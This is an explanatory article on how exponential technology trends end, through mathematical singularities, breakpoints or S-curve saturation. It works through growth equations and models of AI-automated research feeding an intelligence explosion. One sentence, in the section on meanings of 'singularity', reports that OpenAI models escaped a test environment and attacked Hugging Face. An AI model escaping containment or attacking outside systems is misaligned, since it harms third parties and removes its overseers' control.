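# Whether Exponential Technology Trends End at Breakpoints: Mathematical Singularities, Market Crashes and Saturation

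## Exponential growth and the ways it can end

Exponential growth is growth by a constant percentage per unit of time, and many measures of technology have grown this way for years or decades. In *Keynote Transcript* (2003), a talk to circuit designers, Intel co-founder Gordon Moore estimated that the number of transistors the chip industry ships in a year had risen about 300-million-fold in 35 years. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) describes exponential or perhaps faster growth in the time horizon of AI models, a measure produced by the evaluator METR. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

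No such trend can continue forever, as Moore told the designers in the same talk. Sandberg gives a very general reason in *An overview of models of technological singularity*. Even if a civilization spreads through space at the speed of light, the volume it reaches grows only as the cube of time, and exponential growth eventually exceeds cubic growth. Sandberg is less sure about knowledge or culture, where the known physical limits are extremely wide. How and when a given trend will end remains an open question.

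Three models describe how exponential growth can end. A finite-time singularity is a date at which a growth equation gives an infinite level or slope, so a real trend that follows the equation must depart from it before then. A bubble is a rise in prices sustained by the expectation of further rises, and it can end in a crash. A logistic curve, or S-curve, starts out exponential and levels off at a ceiling.

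### Four growth curves

Let $A$ be the growing quantity, $A_0$ its initial value, $k$ its initial growth rate and $t$ the time since the start.

Exponential growth follows $A = A_0e^{kt}$. The quantity doubles in a constant time, $\ln 2/k$, or roughly 70 divided by the percentage growth rate. In *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, a Princeton CITP blog post, the computer scientist Ed Felten gives the examples of a bank balance that grows at 1 percent a year, which doubles in about 70 years, and an economy that grows at 3 percent, which doubles in about 23. He also quotes the popular form of Moore's law, in which computer speed and capacity double every 18 months, or grow by about 60 percent a year. Moore disowned the 18-month figure, which a colleague at Intel derived for processor performance. Moore forecast the number of components on a chip, using a doubling time of one year and,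 later, two.

In superexponential growth, the percentage growth rate keeps rising, so the doubling time shrinks. One example, adapted from Sandberg by adding a starting level $A_0$ and a rate $k$, is $A = A_0\exp(e^{kt}-1)$, in which the exponent grows exponentially.

Hyperbolic growth is a kind of superexponential growth with the form $A = C/(t_c-t)^p$, where $C$ and $p$ are positive constants. The level $A$ goes to infinity at $t_c$, the critical time. In the simplest case, $p=1$, the formula becomes $A_0/(1-kt)$, and the critical time is $1/k$ after the start.

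Logistic growth follows $A = K/(1+(K/A_0-1)e^{-rt})$, where $K$ is the ceiling and $r$ is the rate at which the quantity would grow without a ceiling. Growth per unit of time is greatest at the inflection point, where $A = K/2$, and falls afterward.

All four curves in the table start at a level of 1 with a growth rate of 10 percent a year, compounded continuously. The logistic curve has a ceiling of 100.

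| Year | Logistic | Exponential | Superexponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1.65 | 1.65 | 1.91 | 2 |
| 9 | 2.45 | 2.46 | 4.30 | 10 |
| 9.9 | 2.67 | 2.69 | 5.43 | 100 |
| 10 | 2.70 | 2.72 | 5.57 | infinite |
| 20 | 7.08 | 7.39 | 595 | none |
| 40 | 36.5 | 54.6 | 2 × 10²³ | none |
| 60 | 81.2 | 403 | 6 × 10¹⁷⁴ | none |

After ten years the logistic and exponential curves are still less than 1 percent apart. With measurement errors of a percent or two, no one could tell from that decade of data whether a ceiling existed, let alone where it was. The hyperbola diverges from the exponential much sooner and is 21 percent above it by year 5.

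### How the curves look on a logarithmic plot

On a logarithmic axis, equal steps upward multiply the quantity by equal factors, and the steepness of a line represents the percentage growth rate. An exponential has a constant growth rate, so it is a straight line. A superexponential curve bends upward, and a hyperbola bends upward until it becomes vertical at the critical time. The logistic curve starts almost straight and bends until it is flat. The bend has no definite starting point because the growth rate falls continuously. In the table's example, the rate falls from 10 percent to 9.4 percent after twenty years, 6.4 percent after forty and 1.9 percent after sixty.

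Ordinary axes hide most of this, because on them any exponential seems to shoot straight up near the right-hand edge. The Technium's *The Singularity Is Always Near*, an essay by the technology writer Kevin Kelly, makes the point with a series of charts by Philip Winston. Extend the chart by ten years and the old wall flattens into the foreground, while a new one appears at the new edge. (Kelly calls the remedy a log-log plot at one point. The plot that straightens an exponential has a logarithmic scale on the vertical axis only.)

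Whether a trend is exponential depends on the measure used, just as its shape on a graph depends on the choice of axis. Ord gives the example of chess programs, which have improved roughly linearly on the Elo scale. Elo is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, which gives the odds of beating a given opponent, and the same programs have improved exponentially on that measure.

### Why an exponential has no last date

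An exponential curve has a finite value at every finite date. It also looks the same from every point, because moving forward by a fixed time only multiplies the curve by a constant. *The Singularity is Nonsense*, an essay by the critic Tim Tyler, uses this property to argue that no part of an exponential differs much from any other, so the curve has no "singular" point at which something special could happen.

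A function that goes to infinity can therefore set a last date for a trend only if the trend grows faster than exponentially. The simplest hyperbola has a growth rate of $1/(t_c-t)$, where $t_c$ is the critical time at which it becomes infinite. If we fit it to a true exponential by matching that rate to a constant $k$, we get $t_c = t+1/k$, so at 10 percent a year the singularity is always ten years after the latest fit. A critical time that recedes as new data come in is a good sign that the trend was never hyperbolic.

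Growth can also be faster than exponential without reaching a singularity. The hyperbola in the table doubles after 5 years, then after 2.5 more, then 1.25, and all of its infinitely many doublings fit within ten years. The superexponential curve beside it takes 5.3 years to double, then 3.4, 2.6 and 2.0. These intervals also shrink toward zero, but their sum has no limit, so the curve never reaches infinity. Ord warns against confusing the two cases. If some measure of AI grew by 10 percent one month, 20 percent the next, 30 percent the month after, and so on, its growth would be superexponential without a singularity.

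Felten argues in his post that virtually nothing in the natural or human world grows superexponentially over time. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, objected in a comment on the post that population once grew at 0.001 percent a year, later at 0.01, then 0.1, then 1 percent. The long-run record supports Christiano more than Felten, though Sandberg notes that population stopped fitting a hyperbola around 1970. Superexponential growth does happen, but it has to be shown in each case before a critical time means anything.

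### Four endings, abrupt or gradual

"The trend ended" can mean that growth stopped, that it slowed, that it reversed, or that it switched to a new rate.

Exponential growth in one measure of a technology can end with little effect on the others. Tom's Hardware's *The Mother of All CPU Charts 2005/2006* reported that by 2005 or 2006 the race between Intel and AMD for higher clock speeds had "practically come to a standstill" because faster chips gave off too much heat. Other trends in the same chips continued. *Moore's Law is dead, says Gordon Moore* reported that in April 2005 Moore still expected 10 to 20 years before transistors reached a fundamental limit.

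In a slowdown, the quantity keeps rising but its percentage growth rate falls. The usual example is the logistic curve, which levels off at a ceiling, but a slowdown does not require one. Sandberg's space-faring civilization, which can grow no faster than the cube of time, would grow forever at an ever smaller percentage rate.

In a reversal, the level itself falls. Sandberg describes a model of cities in which wealth and innovation rise more than proportionally with population. Its equation has a finite-time singularity, but the modelers expect resources to run short first, after which growth turns into collapse unless an innovation lifts the constraint. Short reversals are easy to miss on a logarithmic chart. Moore showed 35 years of semiconductor sales, which rose 80-fold with a few dips. He remarked that Intel had to cut a third of its workforce around two of those dips, in 1974 and in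 1984–85.

The last possibility is that one exponential gives way to another. Moore's law slowed this way in 1975, when the doubling time of components per chip went from one year to two. The new rate can also be faster. The cost of DNA sequencing suddenly began to fall much faster than Moore's law in January 2008, when sequencing centers moved to a second generation of machines, according to data from the US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI). The economist Robin Hanson fitted two million years of world output with three exponential modes, for hunting, farming and industry. Their doubling times, in Sandberg's summary, were 224,000, 909 and 6.3 years.

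How suddenly a trend ends is a separate question from which kind of ending it has. A breakpoint is a date when the rule governing the trend changes abruptly. It appears as a kink on a logarithmic plot, like the one in the sequencing data, which has a known cause. Saturation is gradual slowing as a quantity nears a ceiling. The same rule holds throughout, so a logistic curve has no kink, even at the inflection point, where growth is fastest.

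The distinction matters for forecasting because saturation leaves faint traces in the data before the trend levels off (see the table), while a breakpoint may leave none. In 1975, for example, Moore correctly argued that the doubling time would lengthen to about two years, but he expected five more years of yearly doubling first because of a new kind of memory chip he had seen in the laboratory. The chip failed in practice, and the trend broke almost immediately.

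Theodore Modis, in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, holds that every natural growth process that looks exponential eventually proves to follow an S-curve. That may be true of any single process, but as a rule for whole fields it is harder to reconcile with switches like the one in sequencing, after which the trend accelerated.

### What "singularity" means

The word "singularity" is confusing because in discussions of technology it usually has little to do with equations. Sandberg found nine meanings for it in the literature.

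| Meaning | What the word refers to |
|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Exponential or superexponential growth of technology, with economic and social change alongside |
| Self-improving technology | Better technology speeds the development of still better technology |
| Intelligence explosion | Smarter systems improve themselves in a strong feedback loop |
| Emergence of superintelligence | The arrival of minds smarter than human ones |
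| Prediction horizon | A point beyond which people today cannot foresee events |
| Phase transition | A shift to new forms of organization |
| Complexity disaster | Growing interconnection raises both payoffs and instability, until a crisis |
| Inflection point | The moment when growth on a logistic curve turns from speeding up to slowing down |
| Infinite progress | The rate of progress in some field reaches infinity in finite time |

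Only infinite progress requires a mathematical singularity, and Sandberg adds that few people, if any, find infinite progress plausible. An inflection point is nearly the opposite of infinite progress. Writers often combine several meanings of "singularity", and Sandberg complains that critics then dismiss the whole subject as unphysical because they assume it must involve a literal infinity.

Those who do work with singular equations mostly treat the infinity as a sign that the equation may no longer apply. Sandberg compares it to the singularities in theories of gravity, which mark the limits of the theory, and thinks that in a growth model it probably signals a change to some other kind of growth. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (October 2026) reports that recent work on AI that speeds up AI research also treats the date of infinite progress as the point where the model breaks down.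 The paper also mentions the best-known date of this sort, 13 November 2026, which three researchers obtained in 1960 by fitting a hyperbola to world population.

The word "singularity" has drifted furthest from its mathematical meaning in public debate. In his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote of "the long arc of exponential technological progress" and called it "one smooth curve". Taken literally, that describes a curve with no singularity. The essay also describes AI systems that help to build better ones, which could in principle produce faster-than-exponential growth, but it does not distinguish the two kinds of growth. By July 2026 Altman was saying "We are now, like, in the singularity", and Elon Musk agreed, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*. OpenAI models had just escaped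 a test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Brian Jackson, an industry analyst, replied that the models had not set their own goals or shown that they could sustain themselves. This disagreement is about how independent AI systems are, so measuring a growth rate would not settle it.

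## How growth that feeds on itself reaches infinity at a finite date

Exponential growth already involves feedback, because a population twice as large adds twice as many people a year, but its percentage growth rate stays the same. To reach infinity at a finite date, a quantity needs a further feedback that raises the percentage rate as the quantity grows.

### From the growth equation to the critical time

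Suppose the growth rate is proportional to some power of the level $A$, so that it equals $kA^{\delta}$, where $k$ and $\delta$ are constants. The amount added per unit of time is the growth rate multiplied by the level:

$$\frac{dA}{dt}=kA^{1+\delta}$$

The exponent $\delta$ measures the strength of the extra feedback. If $\delta=0$, the growth rate is always $k$ and the result is an ordinary exponential. If $\delta=1$, doubling the level doubles the growth rate.

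To solve the equation, move everything that involves the level to one side, $A^{-(1+\delta)}\,dA=k\,dt$, and integrate from the start, when the level is $A_0$:

$$\frac{1}{\delta}\left(\frac{1}{A_0^{\delta}}-\frac{1}{A^{\delta}}\right)=kt$$

This gives the time $t$ at which the quantity reaches any chosen level $A$. For higher and higher levels, $1/A^{\delta}$ shrinks toward zero, so the time approaches a limit. That limit is the critical time:

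$$t_c=\frac{1}{\delta kA_0^{\delta}}=\frac{1}{\delta g_0}$$

Here $g_0=kA_0^{\delta}$ is the growth rate at the start. Solving for the level instead gives $A=A_0(1-t/t_c)^{-1/\delta}$, a hyperbola.

The exponent $\delta$ can be small. Johansen and Sornette (2001) note in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* that growth reaches infinity at a finite date if the growth rate rises with any positive power of the population. The argument fails at $\delta=0$, because the time to reach level $A$ is then $\ln(A/A_0)/k$, which grows without limit as $A$ increases.

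Mathematicians call such a singularity "movable" because its date depends on the starting level. Under the same equation, a larger initial population reaches infinity sooner. Any date can be treated as the start, so the time remaining is always $1/\delta$ divided by the current growth rate. If $\delta=1$ and the population is currently growing at 5 percent a year, it reaches infinity in 20 years.

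### Adding up the doublings

The same result follows from simple arithmetic. Sornette and Cauwels (2014), in *Financial bubbles*, start with a population of two that grows by 2 percent a year and doubles in 34.65 years. They then double the growth rate to 4 percent, so the next doubling takes 17.33 years. At 8 percent it takes 8.66 years, and so on, with the rate doubling every time the population does. The total is

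$$34.65\times\left(1+\tfrac12+\tfrac14+\tfrac18+\dots\right)=34.65\times2=69.3\text{ years}$$

When the population reaches 1,024, it is growing at 1,024 percent a year and has about seven weeks left before it reaches infinity. Sornette and Cauwels compare the sum to Zeno's paradox, in which an arrow must cover half the distance to its target, then half of what is left, and so on. The arrow arrives because infinitely many shrinking intervals can have a finite sum.

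In this example the growth rate jumps at each doubling and stays constant in between. If it rose continuously in proportion to the population, the formula for $t_c$ would give $1/0.02$, or 50 years.

Halving the doubling time each time is more than a singularity needs. Let the first doubling take a time $T$, and let each later one take a fraction $q$ of the time before it. The total for all the doublings is a geometric series:

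$$T(1+q+q^2+q^3+\dots)=\frac{T}{1-q}$$

The sum is finite for any fixed $q$ below 1. If each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before, $q=0.9$ and the total is $10T$. A technology whose first doubling took two years would reach infinity after 20 years. The first ten doublings, a thousandfold increase, would take 13 years, and the first 22, a four-millionfold increase, would take 18.

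The fraction $q$ and the exponent $\delta$ describe the same feedback. Each doubling of the level multiplies the growth rate by $2^{\delta}$, so it multiplies the doubling time by $q=2^{-\delta}$. The table shows how the strength of the feedback affects a quantity that starts at 1 and grows at an initial rate of 10 percent a year.

| Feedback exponent δ | Length of each doubling, relative to the one before | Years to the singularity | Level at half that time |
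|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 5 | 1.4 |
| 1 | 50% | 10 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 71% | 20 | 4 |
| 0.152 | 90% | 66 | 96 |
| 0.1 | 93% | 100 | 1,024 |
| 0.01 | 99.3% | 1,000 | 10³⁰ |

The bottom row shows why a tiny positive exponent matters less in practice than in mathematics. The quantity has grown by a factor of $10^{30}$ with 500 years still to go, and almost any real trend would meet some limit before then. With strong feedback, however, the level has barely moved at the halfway point, and nearly all of the increase comes at the end.

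### More people, more ideas

For most of history, the extra feedback came from people. Kremer (1993) modeled this feedback in *Population Growth and Technological Change* with two assumptions. The first is that technology is nonrival, meaning that any number of people can use an idea without using it up, so a larger population produces more ideas for everyone to share. The second, which follows Thomas Malthus, is that technology limits how many people the land can feed.

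Under these assumptions, twice as many people improve technology twice as fast, so the population it can support also grows twice as fast. The growth rate of population is therefore proportional to its level, which is the case $\delta=1$. Kremer found support for this in the long-run record and in a comparison of societies that had no technological contact with one another. Those that started with more people had faster technological change and population growth.

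Johansen and Sornette derive the same kind of equation from the logistic equation, $dp/dt=rp(K-p)$, where $p$ is the population, $r$ a constant and $K$ the ceiling. They let the ceiling rise with the population, because more people develop better tools, farming, fertilizers and vaccines. If $K$ is proportional to $p^{\delta}$ with $\delta$ above 1, the ceiling grows faster than the population. The $-p$ term, which slows growth, then becomes negligible, leaving $dp/dt=rp^{1+\delta}$ and a singularity. If the ceiling rises less than in proportion to the population, the population eventually catches up with it and growth saturates, producing an S-curve.

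For most of history, Open Philanthropy writes, new insights about growing wheat or raising sheep led to larger populations, with little improvement in living standards. Its report *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* dates the end of this feedback between output and population to about 1880, after which people had fewer children as output rose. Economic growth stopped accelerating soon afterward and has been roughly constant since about 1900.

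AI could close the loop again by taking the place of the missing people. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes how AI systems expand the effective research workforce, which then builds better AI systems that expand it further. The report adds that earlier technologies had feedback loops too, since better chips power better tools for designing chips. A feedback loop therefore leads to a singularity only if it is strong enough to make the growth rate rise.

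### Solomonoff's computer scientists

The AI researcher Ray Solomonoff worked out a version of this loop in 1985, which Ord retells in its simplest form. Suppose that AI programs take over the research that keeps Moore's law going, and that the first doubling of computer speed takes two years. The programs then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, and the one after that takes six months. The total time for infinitely many doublings is $2+1+\tfrac12+\dots=4$ years, so computer speed reaches infinity after four years.

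The original model is slower and more detailed. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, assumed that computing power per dollar doubled every four years under human researchers, and that someone had to pay for the artificial ones. Let $c$ be the size of the computer science community, human and artificial together, and $x$ the computing power that a dollar buys. Both equal 1 at the start. The two equations are

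$$\frac{dc}{dt}=Rx\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{d\ln x}{dt}=ac$$

The left-hand equation describes buying artificial researchers at a constant rate of spending $R$. If $R=1$, a year's spending at the starting price buys machines equal to the whole human community. The right-hand equation makes the growth rate of computing power per dollar proportional to the size of the community. The constant $a$ is $\ln2/4$, or 0.173, which gives a doubling every four years when only the humans are at work. Combining the equations eliminates $x$:

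$$\frac{dc}{dt}=\frac{a(c^2-1)}{2}+R$$

Once $c$ is large, the squared term dominates and the community grows hyperbolically. Solomonoff calculated that it reaches infinity after 4.62 years if $R=1$, after 11.11 years if $R=0.1$ and after 21.51 years if $R=0.01$. Exact integration gives about a tenth of a year less in each case. Cutting the budget to a hundredth makes the time to the singularity less than five times as long, because the falling price of computing offsets much of the cut.

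Solomonoff also put dates on the model. He guessed that a computer with the power of a human brain would cost $10 million in 1985, so ten thousand of them, enough to match the human community, would cost $100 billion. At the rate of progress at the time, that total would fall to $100 million in forty years. Spending $10 million a year from then on gives $R=0.1$, which puts the singularity 11 years later, around 2036. "Infinity is a bit high", he conceded, but he thought the community was very likely to expand a hundredfold in that time. He considered the critical assumption to be that computing costs would keep falling exponentially. They had done so only because of radically new technologies such as transistors and integrated circuits.

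*A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (Kendiukhov, 2020) splits the process into two phases. Humans design AI until it reaches their own level, and then AI takes over the design. Kendiukhov uses processor performance, which doubles every 18 months, as a crude measure of AI and assumes that humans start 100 times ahead. At that rate, AI catches up in ten years. From then on its growth rate is proportional to its own level, starting from 46 percent a year (compounded continuously), so the singularity comes after another $1/0.46$, or about 2.2, years, for a total of about 12. A tenfold error in the human lead shifts the date by only five years, because exponential growth covers a factor of ten in that time.

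The result is much more sensitive to the exponent. With a small $\delta$, the final phase could last centuries instead of two years. Kendiukhov points out that growth during the exponential phase cannot be used to predict the exponent, because every exponent is compatible with the same growth rate under human engineers. Evidence could come only from a period in which AI speeds up the research but has not yet taken it over.

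### When ideas get harder to find

The models of Solomonoff and Kendiukhov leave out diminishing returns, the tendency for later improvements to take more research than earlier ones. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives examples from AI. Researchers have already made the easy gain of deleting duplicated text from training data and corrected the balance between model size and the amount of training data, and they can't make those discoveries again.

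In 1995 the economist Charles Jones wrote this obstacle into a growth equation, the basis of what economists call semi-endogenous growth theory:

$$\frac{dA}{dt}=kL^{\lambda}A^{1-\beta}$$

Here $A$ is the level of technology and $L$ is the number of researchers. The exponent $\lambda$ is at most 1 because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent $\beta$ is positive because ideas get harder to find. With a fixed number of researchers, the growth rate $kL^{\lambda}A^{-\beta}$ falls as technology advances, so even exponential growth requires the number of researchers to keep rising.

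Now suppose that AI does all of the research, and let $A$ be the efficiency with which it uses computing power. The workforce is then $L=CA$, where $C$ is the available compute. A software improvement that doubles efficiency doubles the number of researchers running on the same chips. Ord substitutes this workforce into Jones's equation:

$$\frac{dA}{dt}=kC^{\lambda}A^{1+\lambda-\beta}$$

With compute held constant, this is the basic growth equation again, with $\delta=\lambda-\beta$. The growing workforce adds $\lambda$ to the exponent, and the growing difficulty of research subtracts $\beta$. A singularity follows if $\lambda$ is larger than $\beta$. With the invented values $\lambda=0.6$ and $\beta=0.4$, for example, each doubling of efficiency takes 13 percent less time than the one before. If $\beta=0.7$ instead, each doubling takes longer than the one before, even though AI does all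 of the work.

Full automation therefore does not guarantee runaway growth. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" lead to an intelligence explosion, but Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that diminishing returns or bottlenecks could prevent one. The exponents may not stay constant either. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that standard models wrongly assume that each doubling of the workforce speeds up progress by the same proportion. Adding workers speeds up research only if they can divide it into useful tasks and do them at the same time. In the equation above, if $\lambda$ fell below $\beta$ as the workforce grew, the acceleration would end. The essay still considers a technological explosion probable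 once R&D is automated.

### How strong the AI loop is

In Tadepalli's model, a singularity can occur without full automation. The model divides AI research into tasks and lets AI improve in two ways. AI can become more capable, which lets it perform a larger share of the tasks, and more efficient, which lets it do more work with the same compute on tasks it can already perform. A singularity requires both, because with efficiency gains alone the tasks left to humans limit progress, and with capability gains alone AI has to spread a fixed stock of compute over more and more tasks.

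Each kind of improvement has a rate of return, the number of times it doubles when cumulative research doubles. For efficiency in the fully automated model, the return is $\lambda/\beta$, so a return above 1 means $\lambda>\beta$. In Tadepalli's model, with compute and human staff fixed, both returns must exceed 1 for progress to accelerate indefinitely. When they do, technology also goes to infinity in finite time. Humans may still do some tasks throughout, provided their share shrinks fast enough.

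Using data on recent AI progress, Tadepalli estimates a return of 3.45 for capability (95 percent interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52). The loop became self-sustaining in 49 percent of simulations that drew the uncertain inputs at random. Even if 1.07 is accurate, the feedback is weak, because each doubling of cumulative research would raise the growth rate of technology by only about 5 percent in the long run. The result depends mostly on how quickly efficiency improves. None of the simulations in the fifth with the slowest efficiency gains produced an explosion, compared with 85 percent in the fifth with the fastest. The model leaves out the compute needed for experiments and for training, either of which could slow progress.

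Cunningham and colleagues use a more general test, which does not depend on a particular list of tasks. They trace every path by which better algorithms affect how fast algorithms improve. One path is direct, since existing discoveries make the next ones easier or harder to find. Another runs through AI capabilities, because better algorithms produce more capable models, which help find still better algorithms. The strength of a path is the product of the percentage effects of a 1 percent change at each step. Acceleration sustains itself if the strengths of all the paths add up to more than 1. That sum is $1+\delta$ in the basic growth equation, so the condition is again that $\delta$ is positive.

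Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that the loop is still too weak to sustain itself. For that, each one-point rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score for AI models, would have to make AI research at least 15 percent more productive. They put the actual gain at about 9 percent since coding agents arrived, and rising. This is compatible with Tadepalli's near-even odds, because they estimate the loop's present strength, while Tadepalli asks whether it would eventually sustain itself if capability and efficiency kept responding to research as they have so far. Both calculations rest on uncertain figures for algorithmic progress. The estimates that Cunningham and colleagues collect range from 1.5 to 10 times a year, though they cover different parts of the training process and different scales.

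More capable AI also earns more revenue, which can pay for more compute and strengthen the feedback, so $C$ need not stay fixed. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models this economic feedback together with research in several sectors that make one another more productive. The economic loop can make up for a software loop that falls short of the threshold by itself. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and 5 percent of research elsewhere led to a singularity within six years. The simulation starts from full automation of software research, so its six years are not a forecast from today.

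### Infinite level or infinite slope

In all of these models the level itself goes to infinity. A growth equation can also break down at a finite level if only the slope becomes infinite. Johansen and Sornette illustrate this with the function defined by

$$p=e^{tp}$$

The equation $p=e^{pt}$ comes from replacing the constant growth rate in the formula for exponential growth with the current level $p$. Because $p$ appears on both sides, a rise in $p$ raises the exponent, which raises $p$ again. Solving for time gives $t=\ln p/p$. This rises from 0 at $p=1$ to a maximum of $1/e$, about 0.368, at $p=e$, and then falls. So the rising curve cannot continue past $t=1/e$, although $p$ is then only about 2.718.

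Differentiating shows what goes wrong at that date:

$$\frac{dp}{dt}=\frac{p^2}{1-tp}$$

The slope becomes infinite at $t=1/e$, where $p=e$, because the product $tp$ equals 1 and the denominator is therefore zero. Just before this critical time, the gap between $p$ and its final value shrinks roughly in proportion to the square root of the time left. The table lists points on the curve as it approaches the critical time.

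| Time | Level | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 1.63 | 5.2 |
| 0.36 | 2.24 | 26 |
| 0.367 | 2.54 | 95 |
| 0.368 (1/e) | 2.718 | infinite |

Johansen and Sornette fit historical data with a formula, $p=a+b(t_c-t)^z$, that covers both kinds of singularity. If $z$ is negative, $p$ goes to infinity as $t$ approaches $t_c$. If $z$ is between 0 and 1, $p$ approaches $a$ and only its slope becomes infinite.

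A real quantity can follow a curve much closer to the critical time when the curve ends at a finite level, because the quantity never has to reach an impossible value. Sornette and Cauwels give the example of a dripping tap. As a drop pulls away, the neck of water holding it thins. The stress on the neck then increases and water flows out of it faster, which thins it further. The process speeds up until the neck breaks and the drop falls. The neck's thickness ends at zero, which is a finite value, but the thinning cannot continue past that moment.

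## Why real feedback loops stop short of a singularity

The growth equations in the last section assume that every improvement speeds up research immediately. A real loop takes time, because a laboratory has to design, train and deploy a better AI model before that model can help build the next one. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, published in August 2026, Ord shows that with this delay, a singularity requires passes around the loop to keep getting shorter, with no lower limit on their length. Otherwise, growth can accelerate forever without reaching infinity at any date.

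### A test for any growth equation

Ord first generalizes the continuous models by letting the slope be any function of the level, $dA/dt=f(A)$. Climbing a small distance $dA$ takes a time $dA/f(A)$, so the climb from the starting level to infinity takes

$$t_c=\int_{A_0}^{\infty}\frac{dA}{f(A)}$$

If this integral is finite, there is a singularity. Ord calls this the blow-up condition, and adds that $f(A)$ must stay positive as $A$ increases, or growth would stall. The condition for superexponential growth is weaker, requiring only that the growth rate, $f(A)/A$, rise without limit.

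When $f(A)$ is a power of $A$, the two requirements coincide, because powers above 1 meet both and other powers meet neither. They differ for $f(A)=A\ln A$. The growth rate is then $\ln A$, which is unbounded, but the integral of $1/(A\ln A)$ is $\ln\ln A$, which is also unbounded, so $A$ does not become infinite in finite time. From a starting level above 1, the solution is $A=A_0^{e^t}$, an exponential whose exponent also grows exponentially.

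The roboticist Moravec (2003) had already explored this border in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*. He used $1+\ln A$ as the extra factor, so that growth could start from a level of 1, and found a double exponential with no singularity. Squaring the factor restored the singularity. Multiplying the unsquared factor by a nested logarithm, $1+\ln(1+\ln A)$, gave a triple exponential that stayed finite at every date, and each additional nested logarithm added another exponential.

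The table compares four growth equations. All start at a level of 1 with a growth rate $k$ of 10 percent a year.

| Year | $kA(1+\ln A)$ | $ke^{A-1}$ | $kA^2$ | $kA(1+\ln A)^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1.91 | 1.69 | 2 | 2.72 |
| 9 | 4.30 | 3.30 | 10 | 8,103 |
| 9.9 | 5.43 | 5.61 | 100 | 10⁴³ |
| 10 | 5.57 | infinite | infinite | infinite |

After nine years, the double exponential is still higher than the curve beside it, even though that curve reaches infinity a year later and the double exponential never does, so a curve's height is a poor guide to whether it has a singularity.

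Ord suggests that $A\ln A$ could arise, for example, if $A$ is the number of AI researchers and each one's contribution rises with the logarithm of $A$ because they learn a little from one another. The futurist Ray Kurzweil preferred this form in 2003 because he found it hard to see how a finite world could yield infinite knowledge. But Ord concedes that it holds only under narrow conditions, since duplicated work or harder ideas could easily push growth below it. If feedback were truly continuous, superexponential growth without a singularity would be little more than a curiosity.

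### Feedback in steps

Feedback between a microphone and a loudspeaker grows in discrete steps, though it seems continuous. If they stand 30 meters apart, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to cross the gap, so the volume rises about once every tenth of a second. Ord calls the time for one pass around a loop its generation time, a term from the study of epidemics and nuclear chain reactions. In AI research, each step can last months or years.

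Suppose that each pass takes a year and adds $A^2$ to the level $A$. Starting from 1, the level goes to 2, then 6, 42 and 1,806. With the same start, the continuous equation $dA/dt=A^2$ reaches infinity after one year, when the stepwise version has only reached 2. The stepwise version then grows very quickly, but its value is finite every year.

If each pass through a feedback loop takes at least some minimum time, the loop cannot reach infinity by any given date, however large the finite gain per pass. Only finitely many passes fit before that date, and each adds a finite amount.

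The result also holds if progress is smooth but depends on the level a fixed time $T$ ago. Progress over the next interval of length $T$ then depends on levels already reached, which are all finite, so the quantity cannot blow up during that interval or any later one. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* proves this for a delayed version of the last section's equation for automated AI research, with the same exponents $\lambda$ and $\beta$. In the long run, the number of doublings since the start grows by a factor of $\lambda/\beta$ every $T$. For the paper's illustrative values, that factor is 1.39, so growth still accelerates rapidly.

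*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) found a related speed limit. Its model has a reproduction number, like that of an epidemic, which is the boost that an improvement gives to later research divided by the rate at which further progress gets harder. When this number is above 1, the effects of an improvement grow from one development cycle to the next. More computing power or staff can speed up this growth, but the effects can never multiply by more than the reproduction number in one cycle. If the number is 2 and a cycle takes six months, the effects can at most double every six months, however much research happens in between.

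### The theorem on discrete steps

A singularity becomes possible again if the passes get shorter. Let $T_n$ be the length of the $n$th pass and $\Delta A_n$ the amount it adds. Ord's theorem gives the exact requirement:

$$A\text{ has a singularity if and only if }\sum T_n\text{ is finite and }\sum\Delta A_n\text{ is infinite}$$

The proof has three steps. If the generation times sum to infinity, only finitely many passes fit before any given date, so their total gain by then is finite. If the gains have a finite sum, the level stays below a fixed bound regardless of the number of passes. If the generation times have a finite sum but the gains sum to infinity, infinitely many passes fit before a finite date, and the level grows without bound as that date approaches.

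Ord uses two loops to show how sharp the line is between having a singularity and not having one. In the first, the generation times shrink as $1/n$ and each pass multiplies $A$ by $2^A$. The sum $1+\frac12+\frac13+\dots$ grows without limit, although very slowly, so this loop has no singularity. In the second, the times shrink slightly faster, as $1/n^{1.01}$, and the $n$th pass adds only $1/n$ to $A$. This loop has a singularity because its gains grow without limit within a finite total time.

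Whether a loop has a singularity may matter little in practice. If both loops start at a level of 1 and take one year for the first pass, the loop without a singularity completes four passes in 25 months and reaches a level with 620 digits. The other loop reaches infinity after about 100.6 years, but one year before then, after roughly $10^{200}$ passes, its level is still only about 460.

The two loops differ in how long each step takes. A curve becomes steeper if each step adds more or takes less time, but only shortening the steps can make the slope infinite by a finite date. Even steps that add just 1 each time are enough if they shorten quickly.

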